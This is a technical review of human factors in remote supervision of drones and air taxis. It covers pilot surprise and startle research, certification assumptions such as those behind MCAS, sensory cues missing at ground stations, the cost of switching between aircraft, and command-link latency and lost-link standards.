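Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, compared how 20 airline pilots handled the same stall with and without warning. The pilots had just practised stall recovery in the simulator. In one test, they knew a stall would occur when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed they had moved on to an experiment about spatial disorientation. As the stall began, the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale next to the throttles, which made them look away from the instruments.

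The pilots took 2.02 seconds on average to make their first control input when they expected the stall, and 4.12 seconds when they did not. These times are measured from when a simulated tailwind began to reduce the airspeed by 75 knots over 5 seconds. At a steady rate, the aircraft would have lost about 30 knots before a pilot who expected the stall responded, and about 60 before a surprised one did. Part of the extra 2.1 seconds came from the surprised pilots looking away, but a supervisor with several aircraft will often be looking elsewhere too.

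The surprised pilots also made more mistakes in the recovery procedure.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the criterion when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before making strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
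| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. All recovered the aircraft, though, and on average they lost only 186 feet (57 m) more height when surprised. Many made mistakes even with warning, which suggests that the short practice session had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that better-trained pilots would resist the effects of surprise.

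*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* reports that in a simulator experiment by Casner and colleagues, 18 pilots responded more slowly and less correctly to stalls, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and engine failures on take-off when the event surprised them. Landman cites another simulator experiment, by Schroeder and colleagues, in which 78% of pilots made errors in recovering from an unexpected stall, although they had practised the procedure many times. That experiment did not include an expected stall for comparison, so surprise may not explain all the errors.

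Martin and colleagues startled 18 airline pilots during an approach in cloud. The pilots had to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway at a set height, and the startle came 40 feet (12 m) above that height. Landman describes the stimulus as a fire alarm and a loud explosion. Five pilots responded normally and six were slightly late. The other seven either abandoned the approach impulsively or responded much too late. Three descended below 100 feet (30 m), and two continued to land from badly unstable approaches.

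*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to question whether surprise is the main problem. In the experiment, 26 pilots flew eight scenarios while they listened to numbers and pressed a button to show whether each was odd or even. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike and a display that went black. Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots.

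But the button presses measured how much mental capacity the pilots had left, not how long they took to deal with the emergency. Even four extra points on the startle scale would correspond to a delay of only 0.2 seconds. The need to fly by hand seems to have mattered more. After the engine failure, pilots answered about a quarter of a second more slowly than in a normal take-off and got two or three more of the ten numbers wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that their surprising events may have been too easy to explain. The result is therefore evidence against adding a fixed delay for every surprise, but it is weak evidence about events that require reframing.

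These experiments measured such different things that they do not give a general figure for the delay. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that a formal meta-analysis of the field was not possible.

### What certification assumes about pilots

To get an aircraft approved, its manufacturer has to show that the crew can deal with its failures, and the result depends on how quickly the manufacturer assumes pilots will react. EASA's minimum assumed reaction time for air taxis is 1.5 seconds, and the ICAO model allows 5 seconds for a first resolution advisory. Surprised pilots in the stall experiment took 4.12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so very few would have reacted within 1.5 seconds. The comparison is rough, because a stall builds up gradually and a pilot may notice a sudden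 motor failure sooner.

US guidance for large airliners assumed that after a failure the pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. Boeing relied on this assumption when it assessed MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. False sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

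The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had tested its assumptions. In a simulator, Boeing moved the aircraft's stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, as MCAS would. Pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the force on the control column and see the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the other effects of a faulty sensor, including alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and the shaking of the control column that warns of a stall. The crews on the accident flights faced all of these at once.

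A prompt first input did not mean that the pilots had identified the problem. On the first aircraft to crash, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew raised it again each time until the last few, when they no longer corrected it fully, but they did not switch off the electric trim, which would have stopped MCAS. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again.

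The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for all such alerts and develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A test of remote supervisors would be open to the same criticism if it presented one clear alert at a time when a real fault would set off several.

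### Whether remote supervisors are affected less or more

There is little direct evidence on startle and surprise in remote supervisors. *Rate of initial recovery and subsequent radar monitoring performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983) is among the closest studies. It compared how participants monitoring a simulated air traffic control display recovered after a startling and a non-startling signal. It is one of four studies that Martin and colleagues cite for impairment of up to 30 seconds, so people sitting safely at a desk can still be startled.

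Remote supervisors are probably startled less strongly than pilots on board, because they are not in danger, they do not feel the aircraft lurch, and designers can choose how loud the ground station's alarms are. Supervisors may still feel sudden stress when they realise that an aircraft with passengers is in trouble.

Physical safety offers less protection against surprise. The pilots in the stall experiment were also safe on the ground, but they responded later and made more mistakes when the stall surprised them. They did not report significantly more anxiety in that test, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both tests. Fear alone is therefore unlikely to explain their difficulties, although their simulator moved, unlike a supervisor's desk.

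Several features of remote supervision could make surprise worse. Landman expects people to find it particularly hard to make sense of an unexpected event after a long period of automated flight. Martin and colleagues write that pilots learn from weeks of uneventful flying to expect that nothing will go wrong. A supervisor also has less context than a pilot on board, and may apply an explanation from one aircraft to another. Someone who has just dealt with a faulty battery sensor on one drone might dismiss a real battery warning on the next, much as the Brisbane crew blamed the autopilot twice.

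In the *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), six remote pilots supervising simulated delivery drones often took some time to notice an unexpected weather update, even though it was on their display. The results concern workload and situation awareness and do not separate surprise from ordinary inattention. In the ship experiment by Veitch and colleagues, longer monitoring had only a slight effect on performance.

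Remote supervisors are probably startled less than pilots on board but surprised at least as much. How much this matters depends on the emergency. An extra 2 seconds makes little difference after a traffic caution that comes 60 seconds before the loss of well clear, but in a free fall from 30 m, thrust has to return within 1.4 seconds. A wrong explanation is more dangerous in slower emergencies. A supervisor who held on to one for 80 seconds, as the Brisbane crew did, would use up all 60 seconds between the traffic caution and the loss of well clear.

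### What training has achieved

Pilots can learn to cope better with unexpected events, but the trials that show this are small. In one of Landman's experiments, two groups of ten pilots practised handling an aircraft with uneven thrust. The first group always knew what would happen and how to respond. The second practised in varied conditions, in a mixed order and with little information beforehand. When both groups faced a new problem, the second was more likely to apply what it had learned and landed successfully more often.

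Landman also tested a four-step checklist for surprising situations. Pilots had to relax, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem and make a plan. Twelve pilots trained with the checklist and 12 without it, then all flew four difficult scenarios. Those with the checklist planned ahead better but responded worse in the first moments, apparently because they tended to start it too early. Such a checklist might help a supervisor whose drone has ten minutes of battery left, but could do harm when a motor fails in a hover.

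A larger trial tested training aimed specifically at startle. The researcher Michael Gillen put 40 two-pilot crews from a major US airline through simulated emergencies, with 20 crews in each of two scenarios, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. Trained crews performed equally well in both scenarios, which suggests that the training helps in more than one kind of emergency. In the high-altitude scenario, success depended most on whether crews identified the problem correctly. Gillen concluded that targeted training can help pilots through the lapse in thinking that follows a startle, but said it was not meant to eliminate startle itself.

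How an airline teaches a method also matters. Landman evaluated one airline's technique, in which a startled pilot slowly turns their head from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Very few pilots used it in the simulator scenario that followed, and the group gave it poor feedback. They had received less explanation and practice than those who learned the checklist.

All these trials tested pilots soon after training, at the controls of a single simulated aircraft. A remote supervisor could also practise with varied and unannounced failures, but might not need the skill until months later. The trials do not show how much of the benefit would remain by then.

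## Understanding the aircraft's state from screens alone

A remote supervisor trying to explain an odd reading has only the information that reaches the ground. A pilot on board has much more, and gets most of it without looking at an instrument. The supervisor may therefore notice a problem later and need extra steps to identify it.

### What a pilot on board can see, hear, feel and smell

*Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008), an FAA report, compares the cues available on board with those in a ground station. Pilots rely on sight more than on any other sense. But people see fine detail only in about the central 1 degree of their view, so pilots have to look straight at a gauge to read it. The whole visual field is about 200 degrees wide, and its outer part mainly detects movement, so a pilot reading a chart can still notice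 the horizon tilt.

Pilots also learn the normal sounds of the engine, the landing gear and the air flowing past, and a change in any of them suggests something is wrong. Their inner ears sense turns and acceleration, and they feel vibration through the seat. On some aircraft, they can also feel the controls become heavy or slack. Smell can help too, as when the crew of Swissair Flight 111, which crashed after an onboard fire in 1998, smelled smoke three minutes before they saw any.

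A pilot on board can notice a problem through hearing, balance, touch or smell while looking elsewhere. A supervisor in a ground station gets almost all information from a screen and has to be looking at the right part of it. NASA's *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* describes an interface for supervising 100 small drones. A central map shows each drone as a moving icon with its planned route, and side panels list the drones, their tasks, recently viewed drones and alerts. On a map like this, a drone that is shaking badly may look the same as one flying smoothly until its software raises an alert.

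A camera restores part of the view, but with less detail. The eye can resolve about 1 minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree), while each pixel of a hypothetical camera that spreads a 120-degree view over 1,920 pixels covers almost 4. Williams cites an NTSB estimate that another aircraft has to span at least 12 minutes of arc, about three pixels on this camera, before a pilot has a reasonable chance of seeing it. A fuselage 2 m across reaches that size at about 570 m, 7 seconds before a collision if the aircraft are closing at 80 m/s.

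The video can also be ambiguous or missing. Williams points out that a remote pilot might mistake turbulence for a distorted signal or a loose camera. Smithsonian Magazine describes the Pioneer, a military drone whose camera retracted just before landing to protect it from a rough touchdown. The remote pilot then had no video, so a spotter at the runway had to tell the pilot by radio when to shut down the engine. In one case, an ambiguous call led to an early shutdown and a crash.

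### How each person would detect ice

Ice on an aircraft adds weight and drag and reduces lift. Williams lists six signs of icing, and a remote pilot normally has access to one of them.

| Sign of ice | Pilot on board | Remote pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Engine displays | Yes | Yes |
| Change in engine sound | Yes | No |
| Change in the sound of the airflow | Yes | No |
| Visible ice on the aircraft | Yes | No |
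| Vibration | Yes | No |
| Change in the feel of the controls | Yes | No |

Suppose a propeller-driven cargo aircraft is flying through cloud on autopilot. As ice builds up, the autopilot holds speed and height by adding power, which starts at 60% and rises by 2 percentage points a minute. After a few minutes, a pilot on board sees ice on a windscreen wiper and hears the engine working harder. The pilot knows what is wrong and can start looking for warmer or drier air.

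The remote supervisor sees an aircraft still on course and at the right height. If the ground station raises an alarm only when power reaches 90%, the alarm comes after 15 minutes, when the aircraft has little power in reserve. On some of the drone displays that Williams reviewed, a number likewise changed colour only once it had crossed a limit. Nothing showed that it was getting close, whereas the coloured arcs on a traditional gauge do show this.

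To find the problem earlier, the supervisor would have to open this aircraft's engine display and realise that 70% is too high for its speed and height. They would then have to rule out other causes, such as a failing motor, sinking air or a faulty sensor, and check the temperature and cloud along the route. A camera might confirm the ice if it could point at the wings, or if ice formed on its lens. Williams did not expect much from cameras, because some drones have none and others carry them for purposes other than detecting ice.

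Each of these steps might take only seconds, but nothing prompts the supervisor to begin. Most of the delay therefore comes before the alarm, and a measurement of takeover time would not include it. An ice detector with its own alert would remove most of the difference between the two people.

A remote pilot can also misread a sudden failure. In April 2006, the pilot of a Predator B, a large military-style drone, accidentally shut off its engine over Arizona while transferring control between two consoles. The forward camera showed the nose dip briefly, and the pilot thought the data link had failed. An alarm sounded, but the ground station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it attributed it to a lost satellite connection. A pilot on board would probably have heard and felt the engine stop. The engine displays should also have shown the loss of power, so the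 remote pilot's difficulty was finding and interpreting the available information.

Williams reviewed accidents involving four types of US military drone and judged that missing sensory information had contributed to between 3% and 19% of them, depending on the type. Among accidents related to human factors, the share ranged from 12% to 80%, but the 80% figure is based on only five accidents, four of which involved missing sensory information. Many of the accident reports lacked the detail needed for a firm judgement. The accidents are more than 20 years old, so these percentages do not apply directly to today's more automated aircraft.

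### Experiments with sound, motion and touch

In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) tested whether sound helps people notice failures. Thirty-two people, half of them pilots, each controlled or monitored one simulated drone for about 40 minutes. Each flight included four failures of the engine or heading control. The faulty reading turned red, and the participant had to press a "recovery" button. Half of the participants also heard engine noise and a beeping alarm.

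Without sound, 25% of participants failed to respond to an engine failure within 5 seconds, whereas everybody responded in time with sound. The same people heard both the alarm and the engine noise, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

Sound did not improve responses to heading failures. The heading turned red once the drone had drifted 10 degrees off course. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed the button before it turned red, but none of the pilots with sound did. Some participants noticed the drift, placed the cursor over the button and waited for the warning. The groups were small, but the result suggests that an alarm helps most with readings that people seldom check, and may delay their response to those they are already watching.

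The measured responses were to an easy task. Participants knew which failures might occur, and each failure had its own button, so they did not have to work out a cause or choose a remedy. Those without sound also generally rated the interface as more complex, but this impression does not show how much longer they would need in a harder emergency.

Motion cues may be more useful to someone flying by hand. *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs* (2010) tested 12 people on a simulator platform that reproduced the movements of a small quadcopter as they flew it using its camera. On such a platform, a gust that pushes the drone also pushes the operator, who can start to correct for it by feel. A supervisor whose drone steadies itself has less use for this cue, except as a sign that the automation is having trouble keeping the drone steady.

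#### Monitoring hazards on the ground and in the air

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether touch could replace or supplement a screen. Eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on each. They watched camera views, wore a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or did both. The screens were off when they used the vest alone. They then reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, and rated their own situation awareness and workload.

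| Vehicle | Information | Self-rated awareness | Self-rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens only | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Car | Vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Car | Screens and vest | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone | Screens only | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone | Vest only | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone | Screens and vest | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when they monitored the drone than when they monitored the car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions on one level around the car. The vest's signals were also harder to interpret for the drone, because the back panel indicated direction and the front panel indicated height. The experiment therefore cannot separate the difficulty of monitoring an aircraft from the effects of the additional positions and more complicated signals.

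The vest significantly raised awareness ratings, with or without the screens, and did not significantly change workload. The higher ratings do not necessarily mean that people knew more, because the awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation felt. In the drone scenario, participants scored 5.5 points higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. About 3.3 of those points came from finding the situation less demanding, and about 2 from feeling that they understood it better. Participants using the vest alone had blank screens, so they may have had less to keep track of.

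Wang and colleagues do not report response times or how accurately participants located the hazards. Participants had no time limit for answering. The hazards started about 50 m away and approached at 15 metres per second, so a real supervisor would have had little more than 3 seconds to react. The study supports further tests of vibration as a cue, but it does not show that supervisors would react in time.

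### When bodily sensations mislead

Pilots on board sometimes have to ignore what they feel. Williams cites an FAA publication that attributes 5% to 10% of general aviation accidents to spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. About 90% of these accidents are fatal.

An illusion called "the leans" begins when the aircraft enters a turn too gradually for the inner ear to detect. When the pilot levels the wings, the inner ear senses that movement, and the pilot feels the aircraft banking the other way. In another illusion, acceleration in level flight feels like the nose rising, and a pilot in cloud who trusts this feeling may push the nose down.

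A supervisor at a desk does not experience these illusions and can read the instruments without overruling a strong physical sensation. A person who controls a drone from a moving vehicle may not have this advantage, because they feel the vehicle's motion while watching the drone's.

But people can also become disoriented without feeling anything. *Spatial Disorientation in Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* distinguishes recognised disorientation, in which a person notices a conflict between their senses and the aircraft's motion, from unrecognised disorientation, in which they do not know that the motion has changed. The unrecognised kind accounts for roughly 90% of disorientation accidents and often results from inattention combined with motion too slight to feel. Remote supervisors cannot feel any of the aircraft's motion, which spares them many false sensations but leaves them open to the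 more dangerous, unrecognised kind. Williams cites a review in which misperception of the aircraft's location or attitude contributed to 10% of military drone accidents.

### The cost of switching between aircraft

Adding engine sounds to a ground station would help less in 1:N operation than when a supervisor monitors a single aircraft. A pilot on board knows that any vibration comes from their own aircraft, but a supervisor of several would have to work out which one a sound came from. Simultaneous sounds also interfere with each other, as Williams notes, so a supervisor could hardly listen for a fault in four engines at once.

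Suppose a supervisor has spent a minute rerouting one of four air taxis when another raises an alert. They first have to match the call sign in the alert to an icon on the map. At 50 metres per second, the aircraft has moved 3 km since they last looked, so the position they remember is out of date. They then have to recall or look up what it was doing, such as climbing to a height agreed with a controller.

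The supervisor also needs to know which mode the automation is in. The aircraft may be following its route, holding its position or already landing automatically, and the same command can have a different effect in each mode. For example, entering a new height might make a cruising aircraft climb but have no effect once it has begun to land. The supervisor can concentrate on the failure only after these steps.

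Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)*, describe two reasons why relying on memory is worse than looking again. Details about one task fade from memory while a person works on another. People also often miss changes that happen while they are looking elsewhere, and researchers have observed pilots missing changes in a flight-mode indicator.

Earlier experiments found mixed effects of interruptions. In one, students watched one, two or three videos of vehicles. Those who were interrupted understood the situation less well but were not significantly worse at perceiving its basic elements. An interrupted supervisor may therefore still know where an aircraft is but no longer understand why that matters. In another experiment, experienced operators who concentrated on chat messages performed their main task worse, although they answered questions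 about the situation no less accurately.

#### Does the number of aircraft matter?

Sadler and Brandt cite research in which controlling several drones considerably increased workload and reduced situation awareness and efficiency. Aerospace America reports that a consultant at a NASA presentation concluded from it that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, acknowledged that the results might not apply to all types of operation.

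In the OSU-Wing study of delivery drones, by contrast, remote pilots' situation awareness improved slightly as the number of drones increased, and their workload did not change, according to Aptima. Their awareness fell when they faced two traffic conflicts, even though their measured workload was lowest then. Low workload is therefore not good evidence that a supervisor understands what is happening.

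The two sets of results are compatible if supervisors lose awareness mainly when aircraft need their attention. Wing's drones flew largely by themselves, so an extra one added little work until something unusual happened. Saephan and Sadler (2025) report that workload and awareness generally depend on the number of aircraft. They also report that NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations has suggested the number of exceptions matters more.

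#### The DRACO study

NASA designed the DRACO study in 2024 to measure how interruptions affect a supervisor's awareness. The participants, drone operators and pilots, watched ten-minute recordings of two or four automated eVTOLs. They had to know enough about the aircraft to be ready to act, but did not control them.

The interruption was a demanding memory task. Participants saw a shape appear in different places and had to say whether each position matched the one three steps earlier. The researchers varied how long the interruptions lasted and how much of the participants' time they took up, and included recordings without interruptions for comparison.

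The recording stopped three times, and participants answered questions for 75 seconds each time. They had to mark every aircraft's location, give details such as its call sign, height, speed, heading and next sector of airspace, and say whether it was climbing, descending or turning. The researchers could check these answers against the recording, so the answers are stronger evidence than self-ratings. Participants also rated their awareness and workload, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

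Chancey and Politowicz expected longer interruptions to reduce participants' perception and understanding, but less so for those with an accurate mental model of the operation. They also expected participants to do worse with frequent interruptions and with four aircraft instead of two. When they presented the study in October 2024, they had tested eight of the planned 30 participants and reported no results.

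DRACO was designed to measure how much people know after an interruption, but not how long they take to recover. A supervisor who answers 60% of the questions correctly might need 3 seconds or 30 seconds to find the missing facts. To measure recovery time, researchers would have to time how long a supervisor takes, after turning to an aircraft, to describe its state correctly or send the right command.

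In a more recent simulation, the air taxi developer Wisk and NASA tested having one supervisor oversee three aircraft on routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area (AIN, July 2026). Air traffic controllers spoke directly to the supervisors in routine and abnormal situations. According to Aerospace Testing International, the teams recorded how quickly supervisors answered radio calls, how long tasks were delayed, and the supervisors' situation awareness and workload. Comparing task delays when a supervisor had stayed with one aircraft to delays when they had just come from another would give a direct estimate of how much time switching adds.

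## Link delay and lost link

A supervisor's screen shows the aircraft as it was a moment ago, and each command takes time to reach the aircraft. Together, these delays add up to a fraction of a second on a good link but can last several seconds on a poor one. If the link fails, no command gets through.

### The parts of the round trip

Suppose a supervisor sees on the camera feed that a drone is drifting towards a building, and sends a correction. The round trip has six parts, not counting the supervisor's own response. The link times in this example are realistic, but the other times are invented.

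| Part | What happens | Direct radio | Geostationary satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and encoding | The camera takes a picture and the onboard computer compresses it | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Downlink | The picture travels to the ground | 25 ms | 300 ms |
| Display | The ground station decodes and draws it | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Command processing | The ground station checks and encrypts the command | 25 ms | 25 ms |
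| Uplink | The command travels to the aircraft | 25 ms | 300 ms |
| Execution | The flight computer decodes it and changes the motor speeds | 75 ms | 75 ms |
| Total | | 300 ms | 850 ms |

With direct radio, the link causes only 50 of the 300 milliseconds of delay, so a faster radio would barely reduce the total. Both totals are far below the 2.5 seconds that DO-365 allows for the two link directions and the traffic display together.

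### Delays on different links

uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in Challenging Terrain* (2024) describes flight tests for the FAA over a lake in Montana. A Cessna light aircraft carried drone equipment with three links: a direct radio in the C-band (around 5 GHz), a 4G mobile connection and a terminal for Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites. uAvionix sells equipment of this kind. Shalkhauser, Ishac and colleagues (2023), in *Control and Non-Payload Communications Generation 7 Radio Flight Test Report*, measured delays on another C-band radio for NASA.

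*5G Aero* (2025) describes a drone built to test 5G connections. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Ground Control ArduPilot Demonstrate MAVLink Telemetry over Iridium Certus* (2026) reports on a test of a small modem for Iridium, an older satellite system that is also in low orbit.

| Link | Typical delay | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| C-band radio (uAvionix) | 25 ms one way | – |
| C-band radio (Shalkhauser and colleagues) | Half of control messages within 50 ms one way | Over 99% within 100 ms |
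| 4G (uAvionix) | About 1 second one way | Over 15 seconds |
| 5G (*5G Aero*) | Over 99% of packets within 40 ms | Spikes when something blocked the line of sight |
| Starlink (uAvionix) | Under 100 ms one way | Numerous spikes |
| Iridium (Unmanned Systems Technology) | From 600 ms for the round trip | 1,600 ms for the round trip |
| Older L-band satellite links (uAvionix) | Over 1 second | Often 5 to 10 seconds |

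uAvionix attributes the 1-second average on 4G to the design of the network. But phones on the ground usually get much faster responses from 4G, so the aircraft's height, the local coverage or the test equipment probably contributed.

Geostationary satellites have a minimum delay that no equipment can reduce. They orbit 35,786 km above the equator, and a message has to travel up to the satellite and down again. At the speed of light, this takes at least

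2 × 35,786 km / 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.239 seconds

A command and its confirmation therefore take at least 0.48 seconds. If the satellite is on the horizon for both the aircraft and the ground station, the longer path raises the minimum to 0.56 seconds. With processing, the round trip usually exceeds 0.6 seconds, and congestion can add more.

By the same calculation, a satellite 550 km overhead adds less than 4 milliseconds in each direction. Iridium's satellites are only slightly higher, so its long delays must come mainly from its slow data rate and its network rather than the distance to the satellite.

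### Sending a route and steering by hand

A delay of 0.3 seconds hardly matters to a supervisor who sends a new route. A drone flying at 30 metres per second starts its turn 9 metres later. The autopilot then flies the turn using onboard sensors, whose measurements do not have to cross the link.

A pilot who steers by hand has to make many small corrections, each based on an old picture. Suppose the aircraft is banked 10 degrees too far, and the pilot rolls it back at a speed proportional to the error they see. If x is the error, T the total delay and k the strength of the correction, then

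x′(t) = −k × x(t − T)

The error changes at a rate that depends on its value T seconds earlier. It decays to zero if k × T is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and oscillates with growing amplitude if k × T is larger.

Suppose the pilot corrects a 10-degree error at 20 degrees per second, so k is 2 per second, and adds 0.2 seconds of their own delay to the totals in the first table. With direct radio, T is 0.5 seconds and k × T is 1.0, so the aircraft overshoots a little and then settles. With the geostationary satellite, T is 1.05 seconds and k × T is 2.1, so the same corrections make the aircraft swing further each time. To avoid any overshoot over the satellite link, the pilot must correct a 10-degree error at no more than about 3.5 degrees per second.

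Engineers call this swinging "pilot-induced oscillation". The pilot makes a correction, sees no effect and adds more. When the aircraft responds, it goes too far, and the pilot's correction in the other direction also arrives late. The pilot can usually stop the oscillation by making gentler corrections or letting go of the controls, but this is hard to do just above a runway.

Operators of remote robots cope with link delay by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and then moving again. This is not possible for remotely piloted aircraft, which keep moving between commands, as Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025) point out in *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*. A multirotor that can hold its own position is a partial exception.

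#### Studies of control with delay

In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, Thirtyacre had experienced pilots fly simulated dogfights with six delays between 0 and 1.25 seconds. The delay affected the outcome in much the same way as slow decision-making by the pilot. Pang and colleagues, who reviewed the experiment, note that fighting at high speed may reduce the harm. Dogfights require constant hard manoeuvring, so the results provide little evidence about how delay affects a supervisor who only selects routes.

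Pang and colleagues simulated a remotely piloted F-16 fighter that had to reach a series of waypoints, with software in place of a human pilot. The aircraft succeeded less often as the delay grew or the signal dropped out more. At certain delays, it circled a waypoint endlessly even without signal dropouts, and a slightly shorter or longer delay prevented this. A human pilot would probably notice the circling and try something else, but the result shows that testing only a few delays can miss a dangerous one.

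A varying delay is often worse than a constant one, because the pilot cannot learn to allow for it. In *ReDrone5G* (2026), a private 5G network had a lower average delay than a public one, but the delay of its control messages varied more. Drones on mobile networks also switch between base stations more often as they climb. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026) reported a switch every 8.5 seconds at high altitude. Just over half the switches shortened the round-trip time, but the worst added 275 milliseconds.

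### What link standards require

RTCA's standard for command-and-control links, DO-377, measures a link by its transactions. A transaction is a complete exchange, such as a command and its confirmation, and has an expiration time after which it counts as failed. uAvionix sets out the definitions in revision A of the standard:

- availability is the probability that a transaction can start when someone needs it;
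- continuity is the probability that a transaction finishes before it expires, if the link was available at the start;
- integrity is the probability that the link does not introduce an undetected error;
- latency is the time within which 95% of the data cross the link in one direction.

Under the last definition, a link that carries 20 messages a second can meet its latency limit even if one message every second arrives late.

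Availability alone also does not show how long the gaps are. Yin (2010) showed an RTCA committee several very different outage patterns that all gave 90% availability. A link that is down for 10% of an hour might have 360 gaps of 1 second or a single gap of 6 minutes. A supervisor might not notice the short gaps, but a drone could lose half its battery charge during the long one.

DO-377 therefore also limits the length of interruptions. Tolpegin, who runs a company that sells links designed to meet the standard, quotes several of its values in *Why RTCA DO-377 Compliance Is Essential to Advanced Air Mobility*.

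| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
| No interruption longer than 3 seconds, in most airspace | Probability of 0.99999 per flight hour |
| The same, on the ground and in airspace without a control tower | Probability of 0.999 per flight hour |
| One-way latency, except for voice | Under 1 second |
| One-way latency for voice | Under 0.155 seconds |
| Undetected error in a transaction | Probability below 1 in 10 million per flight hour |

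The stricter interruption limit allows about one long interruption per 100,000 flight hours, and the other allows about one per 1,000. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day would have one every 100 days under the stricter limit and one every day under the other.

A geostationary link can meet the 1-second limit but not the limit for voice, because the signal's travel time alone is 0.239 seconds. A supervisor using such a link would have to talk to air traffic controllers another way, for example over a ground line. The voice limit may be stricter than controllers need, since Pang and colleagues cite a simulation in which controllers performed no worse with up to 0.35 seconds of delay in ground equipment.

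These values may change because RTCA plans to update DO-377 to cover air taxis, ground movement at public airports and low-altitude parcel delivery (*SC 228 TOR Rev 24*, 2026).

### How an aircraft declares a lost link

International standards describe what should happen when a link fails, but leave the exact times to the operation. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which became applicable on 26 November 2026, defines the stages of a lost link. ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023) sets out ICAO's related rules for the aircraft's behaviour. Together they give this sequence:

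1. Missed messages: the aircraft and the ground station stop receiving each other's regular signals, or receive them too late to be useful. This is an interruption, and the monitoring system has to alert the remote pilot.
2. Timer: the system waits for a set period, the "lost C2 link decision time", in case the link recovers. If it does, the flight continues normally.
3. Declaration: if the timer runs out, the system or the remote pilot declares a lost link.
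4. Preprogrammed procedure: the aircraft follows a route loaded before take-off or updated while the link still worked. In airspace that requires a transponder, it sends code 7400 to tell controllers that it has lost its link. The remote pilot also informs them. In most cases, the aircraft must be able to avoid collisions by itself.
5. Recovery: when the link returns, the system informs both the aircraft and the pilot. The pilot has to take a deliberate action before normal control resumes.

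The last requirement prevents an unstable link from repeatedly switching the aircraft between its procedure and the pilot's commands.

ICAO says the lost-link timer should suit the airspace but gives no number. uAvionix used a 15-second limit in its tests. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time, compared with 90 metres in 3 seconds. But with a 3-second timer, many brief gaps would count as lost links, and the drone might abandon its delivery when the link was about to recover.

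### Believing that a command has arrived

Until the timer runs out, the aircraft keeps following its last instructions, and the supervisor may not realise that new ones are not arriving. The supervisor is especially likely to miss this if only the uplink fails, because telemetry still arrives and updates the map.

Suppose a drone's uplink fails, and 2 seconds later the supervisor tells the drone to turn away from a helicopter. No turn appears on the map, but the supervisor knows that turns take a moment to show up, so they wait. After 5 seconds they suspect that they forgot to confirm the command, so they send it again. The drone receives neither command and follows its old route until its 15-second timer expires. It then begins its lost-link procedure, which might not include a turn away from the helicopter.

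A ground station can reduce this confusion by showing whether the aircraft has received each command. In uAvionix's tests, a new flight mode appeared in red until the aircraft confirmed it, then turned white. The alert that ICAO requires also helps, but the ground station can detect a failed uplink only from a missing confirmation or a report from the aircraft, and both take time.

The supervisor can make the opposite mistake if only the downlink fails. The aircraft still receives every command, but the supervisor sees a frozen picture and no confirmations. If they send "climb 50 metres" twice, the aircraft may climb 100 metres. "Climb to a height of 150 metres" is safer, because repeating it has no further effect.

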